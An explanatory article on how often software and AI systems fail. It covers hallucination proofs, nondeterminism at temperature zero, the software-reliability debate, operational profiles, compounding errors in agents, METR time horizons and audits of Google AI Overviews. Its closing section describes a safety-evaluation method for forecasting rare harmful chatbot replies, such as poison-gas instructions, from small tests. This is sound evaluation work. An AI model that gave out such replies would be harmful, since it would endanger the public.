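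Proofs based on the limits of computation reveal the least about how often real systems fail. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept a proof that every language model fails on infinitely many inputs. But they show that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting such an input can be made as close to zero as desired. This is possible because an infinite set of inputs can be one that users almost never enter, such as questions longer than a million pages. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, shows that for some families of mathematical questions, a program that never answers wrongly must leave some answerable questions unanswered. He adds that his theorem does not estimate how often real systems hallucinate.

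The conclusion also depends on the formal model. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) describes a model in which an algorithm learns a language from examples alone. For a very broad class of languages, the algorithm can stop making errors after a finite time.

To find out how much of its 1 percent error rate is unavoidable, the company has to look at the misread pages. Suppose a clerk checks one day's 100 misreadings and finds 20 on smudged pages and 80 on legible ones. If the reader gets half of the smudged pages wrong, there were about 40 of them, and the unavoidable error rate is about 0.2 percent. The other 0.8 percent can be reduced, although doing so may cost more than it is worth.

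### What a further reduction costs

Error rates fall much faster on some tasks than on others. Changing the model was enough to reduce errors in letter counting, but progress has been slower on images altered slightly to cause errors. The National Academies reported in 2025 that researchers had not reached an accuracy much above 70 percent on RobustBench, a standard test that uses such images.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They also tested a simple way to reduce these rates further on 4,326 factual questions. A model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and withheld its answer if they did not. Wrong answers fell from about 28 to 9 percent of all questions for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 44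 to 14 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5. The method required two extra runs of the model per question and also reduced right answers, from 71 to 61 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49 to 42 percent for GPT-5.

Guo and Li's theorem shows that, when true statements are rare, a model that recognises stored facts needs at least log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact if it accepts every true statement and a share ε of the false ones. That is 6.6 bits at 1 percent, 10.0 at 0.1 percent and 13.3 at 0.01 percent. Each tenfold reduction in errors adds the same 3.3 bits to the minimum but prevents only a tenth as many errors as the one before, so the added memory per prevented error rises tenfold each time.

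Reducing errors by adding training data can take much more time and labor. Suppose the reducible part of the invoice reader's error halves whenever the company quadruples its training set. Cutting that part tenfold, from 0.8 to 0.08 percent, then takes 100 times as many examples, or 5 million invoices. The company would need about 500 days to receive them, and clerks would have to enter every amount. The total error would still be 0.28 percent, because smudged pages contribute 0.2 percent regardless of the training set's size. Asking suppliers for clean copies of the 40 smudged invoices a day would remove that part without retraining, provided a person or program can identify them.

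## Deterministic software also has a failure rate

The tax function makes no random choices and was not trained on data, but it also fails at a rate the company can measure. Suppose 3 percent of the invoices have a two-digit year, and a third of those are for goods that have always been exempt. The function then returns the wrong tax on the other two thirds, which make up 2 percent of all invoices, or 200 a day. That is twice the reader's failure rate, so having a failure rate does not distinguish learned components from other software.

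### Deterministic, predictable and correct

A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and state, where the state is everything the program has stored from earlier runs. It is predictable if someone can know its exact output without running it. It is correct if it meets its specification on every permitted input. People often treat these as one property, but most combinations of them exist:

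| Component | Deterministic | Predictable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tax function after its repair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tax function with its defect, once a developer knows about it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A pseudo-random number generator that meets its specification | Yes | No | Yes |
| The invoice reader with frozen parameters, always returning the likeliest amount | Yes | No | No |
| A sorting program that makes random choices | No | No | Yes |
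| A language model that draws its tokens at random | No | No | No |

No program fills the two remaining combinations, because nobody can know an exact output in advance if it varies by chance.

A pseudo-random number generator produces numbers that look random, for example to shuffle the cards in a computer game. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, point out that the same starting value always produces the same numbers, so developers can test the program. But the only available way to predict the numbers is to run the generator. Their other example is a program that applies a short formula a great many times, each time to the previous result. The computer rounds each result, and the tiny errors grow until nobody can tell whether the final number should be above or below a half.

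The sorting program sorts invoices by amount. It picks one invoice at random, moves smaller amounts in front of it and larger ones behind it, and then does the same within each group. Two invoices for 1,750 may change places from one run to the next, but the specification allows either order, so the output is always correct.

The frozen reader, by contrast, repeats its mistakes. It misreads the same 1 percent of pages every time and reads the rest correctly, so its 99 percent accuracy does not mean that it has a 1 percent chance of misreading each page.

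Predictability depends on what people know. Before the accountant noticed the problem with two-digit years, the wrong tax sums would have surprised everyone, even though the code was just as deterministic then.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a language model's choice of tokens. At temperature zero, the program always picks the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answer often varies.

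The variation starts with rounding. A computer stores most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A language model adds a very large number of values to score each token.

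The order of addition varies because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software chooses an order that suits the size of the batch. That size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. Many people assume that the order varies because thousands of small processors work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, rejects this explanation because parallel processors can repeat the same large multiplication a thousand times and get identical results.

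Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the company changed the software so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical.

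A rounding difference changes a model's choice of token only when two tokens have almost the same score. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices when it processed texts alone and in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 of 32,640 choices (0.19 percent), all of them near-ties. Running the texts alone a second time changed none. The effect also depends on text length. In another test, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the scores at more than half of the steps for texts of 384 tokens, but at none for texts of 512. Testing only the longer texts would therefore miss the variation.

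Besides batches, reused calculations can also make outputs vary. Servers often save their calculations for the opening of a text and reuse them when another request begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested this on 80 multi-step tasks, with requests sent one at a time. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse switched on, the model Qwen2.5-7B took a different course in 37 percent of the tasks, and in 83 percent when the researchers had compressed its parameters to four bits each. When they restored the saved calculations to the same state before each run, the outputs repeated exactly. The server was deterministic, but its output depended on the saved calculations as well as the user's request.

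A user cannot remove this variation by fixing the random seed, the starting value for random draws. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the drawing of tokens, so the server's arithmetic needs a separate remedy. Software that makes the arithmetic repeatable is slower. In a test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the repeatable software. *CoRun* (2026) proposes a method with less overhead, which fills each batch to a fixed size while the model is generating text.

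Answers can vary without being wrong. Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City, so either answer is correct when a model is asked for his birthplace. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, reusing saved calculations made some right answers to arithmetic problems wrong and some wrong ones right, with no detectable net change in accuracy.

### Whether software can fail by chance

Engineers have argued for decades about whether a program can have a probability of failure. Cusick dates the first mathematical model of software reliability to 1967. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts discussions some thirty years earlier in which software experts called such probabilities meaningless. The experts argued that software fails systematically, meaning that a program that has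 failed in certain circumstances will fail whenever exactly those circumstances return.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, makes a similar distinction. A random hardware failure results from wear or other physical decay and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure results from a mistake, for example in the design or the operating instructions, and can be prevented from recurring only by correcting that mistake. Replacing a worn relay with a new one of the same type fixes the problem, but reinstalling the tax function would not, because the new copy would contain the same line. Engineers calculate failure rates for random hardware failures and guard against systematic ones mainly through strict development and checking methods. The frozen reader's misreadings are systematic in this sense, even though nobody can find a line to correct.

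The safety engineer Nick Tudor (2015) argued in a mailing-list message, *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, that software has no "reliability" because it is not random, though he accepted that its environment almost certainly is. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, add that programs do not corrode or suffer fatigue, and say the only reliability figure they could give a mechanical engineer for a program is 1 or 0.

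They mainly criticize the Bernoulli process, a model that treats each run of a program like the toss of a biased coin, with the same chance of failure every time. One of their counterexamples is a program that adds 1 to a counter on each run. The counter cannot exceed 65,535, so the program works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails on 29 February 2020. In both cases, a long record without failures would make people very confident in the program just before it failed.

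The opposing side includJohn Musa, a pioneer of software reliability, Bev Littlewood and Peter Ladkin. In *Software Reliability and Dependability*, Littlewood and Strigini (2000) agree that a program that failed on an input will fail on it again until someone removes the defect, but they say that "systematic" describes only how a defect turns into a failure. Users care about when failures happen, which nobody can predict because nobody knows all the future inputs or all the defects. Anyone who knew which inputs would fail could use that knowledge to fix the program.

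Ladkin and colleagues compare this to throwing a die, where probability is useful even though the throw is deterministic. The laws of physics determine how the die lands, and onlookers who filmed the throw could in principle compute the result before the die came to rest. Onlookers without a film have to bet, and they do best if they give each face a one in six chance.

Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-day example a textbook mistake in testing. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, testers must sample all the dates on which people will use it. They accept that it is not always appropriate to assume a constant chance of failure, and point to more general models for those cases, but say the assumption suits many practical situations. For example, they consider it reasonable for the system that shuts down a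 nuclear reactor in an emergency, because a year may pass between emergencies. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, likewise replies that the counterexamples do not meet the conditions for using the model.

In the long run, the program with the counter fails once in 65,536 runs. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point should give the next run a 1 in 65,536 chance of failing. A developer who knows the defect and the current count needs no probability, because she can tell which run will fail. So the program does have a failure rate, and a probability is the right way to express the first observer's uncertainty. But Daniels and Tudor are right that failures need not be independent of one another, and that 65,535 successes after a restart are weak evidence about the next run.

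Official standards reflect the disagreement. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, even though it distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. DO-178C, the standard for software in aircraft, states that developing software to a particular level of rigour does not give it a failure rate. But both sides accept that testing cannot confirm the extremely low rates aviation demands, such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours.

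### How much use falls on failing inputs

If software failure has a probability, it depends on two things: which inputs make the program fail, and how often those inputs occur. The second is the operational profile, an idea that Musa set out in a 1993 article. Each occasion on which someone calls on the program is a demand, and the formula is

probability of failure on demand = sum over all inputs x of p(x) × F(x)

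Here p(x) is the share of demands that have the input x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives this formula for safety systems, where only dangerous failures count, but the same sum works for any kind of failure.

For the tax function, we can group the inputs instead of listing every amount and date:

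| Invoices | Share of demands, p | Failure, F | p × F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit year | 97% | 0 | 0% |
| Two-digit year, taxable goods | 2% | 1 | 2% |
| Two-digit year, always exempt | 1% | 0 | 0% |

The probability of failure on demand is 2 percent. Chance enters only through p, since F is fixed for every invoice.

The same sum applies to the frozen reader, with scanned pages as the inputs. If the reader drew its tokens at random, F(x) could lie between 0 and 1. For example, F(x) would be 0.05 on a faint page where the reader had a 95 percent chance of giving the right amount. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) count a random program's seed as part of its input, so F is again always 0 or 1.

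They also use these terms to separate correctness from reliability. A program is correct if its set of failing inputs is empty, and its reliability depends on how much of its use falls within that set. A single failing input proves that a program is incorrect but does not show how often it fails in use. A correct program has a failure probability of zero under every operational profile. An incorrect program may also have a failure probability of zero under one profile, as the tax function would if every supplier typed the year in full.

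Ray and Thakkar illustrate this with a simple safety monitor, a program that receives a whole number and should report whether it is safe. For any number below 50, the monitor correctly returns "SAFE". At 50 and above, it has a defect that causes a failure only if the number also meets a second condition, which may be too complicated to analyse. Small numbers are much more common than large ones. A tenth of the inputs are 1, and each further number is 0.9 times as common as the one before it. The share of inputs that are at least 50 is therefore

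0.9⁴⁹ ≈ 0.0057

The defect can affect at most 0.6 percent of inputs, whatever the second condition is. If half of the inputs in that range met the condition, the failure rate would be about 0.3 percent.

This example is hard for both of the usual methods. Mathematical analysis can prove that every input below 50 is safe, but it may be unable to analyze the complicated condition. Random testing can handle any condition, but only about 1 test in 175 reaches the dangerous range. Ray and Thakkar wrote a program that first proves the inputs below 50 are safe and then runs random tests only on the rest.

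The 0.6 percent limit depends on both the monitor and its operational profile. If 5 percent of the inputs were 1, and each higher number were 0.95 times as common as the one before, the share at 50 or above would be 0.95⁴⁹, or about 8 percent. The defect could then affect fourteen times as many inputs, even though the program was the same.

### Defects that cause a failure once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams published a study of the defects in nine large IBM software products. Zhao reports that about a third of the observed defects each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. If 5,000 customers run the same product, such a defect will cause a failure for one of them about once a year, but any one customer will probably never see it.

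Zhao calculates that removing 100 defects that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years prevents 100/5,000 = 0.02 failures a year. Removing one defect that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2, ten times as many. A program with hundreds of rare defects can therefore be more reliable than one with two common defects, so the number of defects alone is a poor guide to how often users will meet a failure.

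Adams concluded that most of the benefit of preventive repair comes from fixing a small number of frequently triggered defects, which people tend to find early in a product's life. Repairs can also introduce new defects, so correcting a very rare one may do more harm than good. This is a strong argument against repairing every defect, but it is based only on how often failures happen. If a failure could kill someone, even one every 5,000 years may be too many, especially when thousands of copies are running.

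### The same program, different users

A program has no single failure rate, because the formula includes the operational profile. The defect in our tax function causes 200 failures a day at the invoice company, but it would never cause a wrong sum at a company whose suppliers all type four-digit years.

Zhao argues that the same is true of language models, and that people should therefore assess a model's reliability for specified users and conditions of use. One of the studies that Zhao cites found that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. Take two users whose questions resemble these sets. If nine tenths of the first user's questions are of the easier kind, and nine tenths of the second user's are of the harder kind, the expected accuracy is

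first user: 0.9 × 90.9 + 0.1 × 55.2 = 87.3 percent

second user: 0.1 × 90.9 + 0.9 × 55.2 = 58.8 percent

The second user would get more than three times as many wrong answers from the same model. Users may also disagree about what counts as a failure. One person may accept a clumsy email that another has to rewrite.

An operational profile for a language model has to cover how people phrase and lay out their requests as well as what they ask. Zhao compares a language model with a calculator that ignores spaces, where programmers can guarantee that "17+25" and "17 + 25" give the same result. When researchers changed the format of their prompts to the model LLaMA-2-13B but not the meaning, its accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points.

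Zhao presents this as a research programme, and nobody has yet tested the whole method on a working service. The basic claim follows from the formula and needs no such test. If two users' inputs differ and the model does better on some inputs than on others, their failure rates will usually differ too. It is still uncertain whether anyone can measure a user's profile well enough to make the resulting figure useful.

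### A difference of kind or of degree

The tax function and the reader both fail some of the time, and the tax function currently fails more often. The frozen reader is also as deterministic as the tax function.

The difference in kind is what people can do about the failing inputs. A developer can describe all the inputs on which the tax function fails as "taxable invoices with a two-digit year" and can make them all work by changing one line. Nobody has such a description of the pages the reader gets wrong, and some of those pages are so smudged that no reader could reliably get them right. The company can therefore reasonably demand a failure rate of zero from the tax function, but not from the reader.

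This difference shrinks as conventional programs grow. Littlewood and Strigini observe that no single person fully understands some large systems, so the inputs that make those systems fail are also largely unknown. Adams's figures suggest that finding the rarest defects would often cost more than it saved. A customer of one of those IBM products, much like a user of the reader, could expect some failures and in practice needed to know how often they would happen.

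Even in a very large program, though, correctly fixing a defect prevents every later failure from it, whereas retraining the reader doesn't guarantee that an error won't recur.

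## What 99 percent accuracy means in operation

At 99 percent accuracy, the invoice reader misreads about 100 of the day's 10,000 invoices. That averages one error about every 14 minutes if it works around the clock, or about every 5 minutes if it does the same work in one eight-hour shift.

### Errors in a batch and errors in a day

The same rate looks very different to a single supplier. A supplier who sends two invoices a week can expect about one misreading a year. For a batch of n invoices, if one misreading makes the others no more or less likely,

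chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a component processes each invoice with 99 percent accuracy and errors are independent, a batch of 100 invoices has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one error. Such batches average one error, but about 37 percent contain none, 37 percent contain exactly one, and 26 percent contain two or more. With 69 invoices, the chance of at least one error is just over 50 percent.

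The daily number of misreadings also varies by chance. It would fall between 80 and 120 on about 19 days out of 20, but real misreadings tend to come in clusters, which makes the worst days worse than this range suggests.

The table gives the expected number of errors for other accuracies and volumes.

| Accuracy | 100 uses a day | 10,000 uses a day | 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 a day | 100 a day | 100,000 a day |
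| 99.9% | 1 every 10 days | 10 a day | 10,000 a day |
| 99.99% | 1 every 100 days | 1 a day | 1,000 a day |
| 99.999% | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 10 days | 100 a day |

A service used 10 million times a day needs 99.999 percent accuracy to make as few errors as our company makes at 99 percent. A small firm with 100 invoices a day might accept 99 percent, since one clerk can easily deal with one wrong amount a day.

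Percentages also make improvements hard to compare. Raising accuracy from 90 to 91 percent removes one error in ten, while raising it from 99 to 99.9 percent, a smaller gain in percentage points, removes nine in ten.

### Tasks with many steps

Suppose the company now gives a bigger job to an AI agent, a language model that works through a task step by step and uses other programs along the way. The agent has to settle a supplier's account for the year by finding the invoices, matching them to payments, and chasing the differences. This takes 100 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time. If every step must succeed and the errors are independent,

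chance of settling the account correctly = 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent

At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, the agent would have a 90 percent chance of settling an account correctly. To settle 99 percent of accounts correctly, it would need 99.99 percent accuracy at every step.

Both assumptions are questionable. An agent can notice that the payments do not add up, go back and find the invoice it missed. If it repairs half of its errors before they do any harm, 0.5 percent of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of success rises from 37 to 61 percent. If it repairs nine tenths of them, the chance is 90 percent. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, compared failed attempts by an early version of GPT-4 with those of a newer model and found that the older model often repeated an action that had not worked, while the newer one was much better at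 adapting to its mistakes.

The errors may not be independent either. Suppose half of the accounts are simple, and the agent never makes a mistake on them, while on the other half it gets 98 percent of steps right. Its average is still 99 percent per step, but it now settles 57 percent of accounts correctly:

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 57 percent

In the best case, all the errors fall in 1 percent of the accounts, and the agent settles the other 99 percent perfectly. In the worst case, every account contains exactly one error, and the agent settles none. An average accuracy of 99 percent per step is compatible with any result between these two, so the company has to test whole accounts to find out how many the agent settles correctly.

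A step may also become harder when it is part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave two language models the same task at two lengths and compared their accuracy on the opening steps, which both versions shared. In all four experiments, doubling the number of steps made the models less accurate on the shared ones. The largest part of the effect came from the models having to look things up in longer lists. If the company measured step accuracy on short jobs, the result could therefore be too optimistic for long ones.

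### The half-life model

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives agents a range of tasks, mostly in software, and measures each task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The time horizon measures difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much sooner than the human.

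The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that a very simple rule fits these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has got. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance:

chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, or 50 percent horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

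This is the calculation for the supplier's account in another form. An agent that gets 99 percent of its one-minute steps right has a half-life of 69 minutes, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. The formula also gives the longest task that such an agent can do at other success rates:

- 80 percent: 22 minutes
- 90 percent: 10 minutes
- 99 percent: 1 minute
- 99.9 percent: 6 seconds

If Ord's rule holds, an agent's 50 percent horizon must be about 70 times as long as a task before the agent can do that task 99 percent of the time. METR found in 2025 that horizons were doubling every seven months, and Ord calculated that the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon.

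The best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. From that, the rule predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15. Ord judged that across all the agents his curve fitted about as well as METR's, though his has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He warned that he had not made a formal statistical comparison, and that the rule might not hold for other tasks.

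People did better on the longest tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20 percent of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the prediction is 0.4 percent. (Ord gives 6.25 percent, but 12 hours is eight halvings.) Perhaps people are better at correcting their mistakes. But the human figures also combine people of different ability, and Ord points out that the success rate of such a mixed group falls more slowly than any single half-life would predict, even if each person's failure rate is constant.

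The same can happen when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on easy tasks and half an hour on hard ones, and half the tasks are easy. It succeeds on 84 percent of easy one-hour tasks and 25 percent of hard ones, or 55 percent overall. On two-hour tasks, the figures are 71 and 6 percent, or 38 percent overall. Squaring the overall one-hour result would give only 30 percent. Someone who saw only the overall results might conclude that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on, although its failure rate stays constant within each task.

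Ord has since changed his mind. According to Zhao, he concluded in 2026 that agents probably have no constant half-life and that their failure rate falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that success curves cannot establish this. The curves behind Ord's new conclusion could come from agents whose failure rate falls, stays constant or rises within each task, as long as the tasks differ enough in difficulty.

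Running the same task several times shows whether an agent fails on it every time or only sometimes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports repeated runs for GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50 percent success rate does not mean that every attempt has an even chance of success. A user who tries again after a failure may be repeating a task that the agent can't do.

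The half-life is therefore a useful rule of thumb for how quickly reliability falls as tasks get longer, but it is weak evidence about what goes wrong during a task.

### How long a task agents can complete

The 50 percent horizon has grown rapidly since Ord wrote. Cotra reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026). METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, under the half-life rule, the 99 percent horizon would trail the 50 percent horizon by about 22 months rather than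 four years.

Horizons are much shorter at 80 percent success than at 50 percent. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) cites METR's figures for GPT-5, which are 25 minutes at 80 percent and 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50 percent. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones, a wider gap than the factor of three in Ord's rule. If GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is a 40-hour working week and the old ratio still holds, its 80 percent horizon is roughly 7 to 10 hours.

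A company that wants 99 percent cannot look up the horizon at that level, because METR does not publish it. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimates extrapolated from the other figures differ too much to be very useful. For GPT-5, the half-life rule gives a 99 percent horizon of 2 minutes, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the 50 and 80 percent figures, gives half a minute.

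Even the 50 percent figures are uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR (2026) counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said the choice of tasks alone often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The November update added much longer tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The rate of improvement is therefore better established than any one model's horizon.

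Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A horizon also depends on the kind of work, just as a failure rate depends on the operational profile. METR's original tasks all had results a program could check. The update added some tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares estimates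 extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google collected on their internal work. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The invoice company should also be careful about assuming that an agent with a horizon of a week on software tasks can do a week of bookkeeping.

### When the target is rare

Accuracy can be badly misleading when a component looks for something unusual. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the company's invoices is fraudulent, and a learned component, the fraud detector, judges 99 percent of fraudulent invoices and 99 percent of honest ones correctly. On an average day it produces these results:

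| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Honest | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.8 | 9,890.2 | 10,000 |

Only 9.9 of the 109.8 alarms, or 9 percent, concern a real fraud. The detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of honest invoices, but there are so many honest invoices that these false alarms are ten times the number of frauds.

In general, if b is the base rate, the share of all cases that are of the kind sought, then

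share of alarms that are real = s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

where s is the share of frauds that set off an alarm and f is the share of honest invoices that do. If 1 invoice in 10 were fraudulent, the same detector would be right in 92 percent of its alarms. With fraud at 1 in 1,000, the company would have to reduce false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent of honest invoices before even half of the alarms were real.

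A program that never raises an alarm is right about all 9,990 honest invoices and wrong about the 10 frauds, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. That is higher than the accuracy of the detector, which makes ten times as many mistakes, even though the program is useless for finding fraud.

The detector may well be worth having despite its false alarms. A clerk can find nearly all of the day's frauds by examining the 110 flagged invoices instead of all 10,000. But if the company automatically froze the account of every supplier whose invoice the detector flagged, it would freeze the accounts of about a hundred honest suppliers a day. The company therefore needs to know what share of frauds the detector misses, what share of its alarms are false, and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

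### Counting errors at Google's scale

Google's AI Overviews are short answers that a language model writes from web pages. Google shows them above its search results, with links to the pages, and more than 2 billion people see them. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested how well the answers match the pages they cite. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they entered 55,393 queries trending in the United States and got an overview for 13.7 percent of them. They then had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages.

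The cited pages did not properly support 11.0 percent of the claims. No cited page addressed the point in 7.0 percent of all claims, a page contradicted the claim in 2.7 percent, and the pages disagreed with each other in 1.4 percent. Two people checked a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 of each type, and agreed with 98. The other two verdicts were too favorable to the overview.

An unsupported claim can still be true. One overview claimed that tickets for the 2026 Coachella festival were available from the seller AXS. None of the cited pages mentioned AXS, but AXS could still have been selling them. Xu and colleagues also left out pages from YouTube, Facebook and other social media, which are hard to collect automatically, so a claim whose only support was in a video counted as unsupported. When a claim contradicts its cited page, either the overview or the page could be wrong.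 A claim can also match its source and be false because the source is wrong. The audit measures whether readers can use the links to confirm what they have read, so its 11 percent is not the share of claims that are false.

The AI company Oumi used questions with known answers to test whether Google's overviews were correct and whether the cited pages supported them. Oumi reports that about 91 percent of the overviews from the Gemini 3 model contained the correct answer. Only 39 percent of all overviews were both correct and fully supported. Another 52 percent gave the correct answer but included at least one claim that the cited pages did not support.

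The 11 and 52 percent figures differ partly because the two studies count different things. Overviews in the audit contained 13 claims on average. If each claim had an independent 11 percent chance of lacking support, only 0.89¹³, or 22 percent, of overviews would be free of unsupported claims. The same system can have very different failure rates per claim and per answer, so a failure rate means little unless the reader knows which one it is.

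News outlets used Oumi's results to estimate the number of wrong answers worldwide. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) recounts that the *New York Times*, which had commissioned the test, arrived at tens of millions an hour. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* sets out a calculation of this kind:

5 trillion searches a year × 50 percent with an overview × 9 percent wrong = 225 billion wrong answers a year

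That is about 616 million a day. The number of searches comes from Google, but the other two figures are much less certain. If 13.7 percent of searches produced an overview, as in the audit, the result would fall to 169 million a day. The audit's figure may be too low for this purpose, because half of its queries were about sports and few were phrased as questions. Queries phrased as questions produced an overview 65 percent of the time.

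The 9 percent error rate is also open to dispute. It comes from SimpleQA, a standard set of short factual questions. A Google spokesperson quoted by TechSpot objected that these questions do not reflect what people search for. Oumi used AI to check the answers, which could add errors. Popular Science's *Study* notes that repeating a search may turn a wrong overview into a correct one.

Nobody outside Google can therefore say precisely how many wrong answers people see, but the number is large on any plausible assumptions. If only 13.7 percent of searches produced an overview and 99 percent of the overviews were right, about 19 million a day would still be wrong.

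### Forecasting rare behaviours from small tests

Some failures are too rare to turn up in a test of ordinary size. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 leads a chatbot to explain how to make a poison gas. A test with 1,000 requests has only a 2 percent chance of revealing this, but a service that receives 10 million requests a day would give out the instructions about 200 times a day.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such behaviour before anyone has seen it. Because language models usually draw their words at random, a request that gets a harmless reply now has some chance of getting a harmful one next time. Testers can often calculate this chance from the probabilities that the model gives to the words of a harmful reply. Jones and colleagues call it the request's elicitation probability. If n requests have the elicitation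 probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

When every p is 1 percent, this is the formula for a batch of invoices.

In practice the probabilities differ enormously, and much of the risk comes from the few highest ones. A small test is unlikely to include the most dangerous requests that a large service will receive. The method therefore estimates how the highest probability grows as the number of requests increases:

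1. Measure the elicitation probability of each request in the test.
2. Take the ten highest and write each of them as 10⁻ᵏ, so that a smaller k means a more dangerous request.
3. Estimate the factor by which k shrinks each time the number of requests grows tenfold.
4. Assume that k goes on shrinking by this factor, and calculate the highest probability for the number of requests expected in use.

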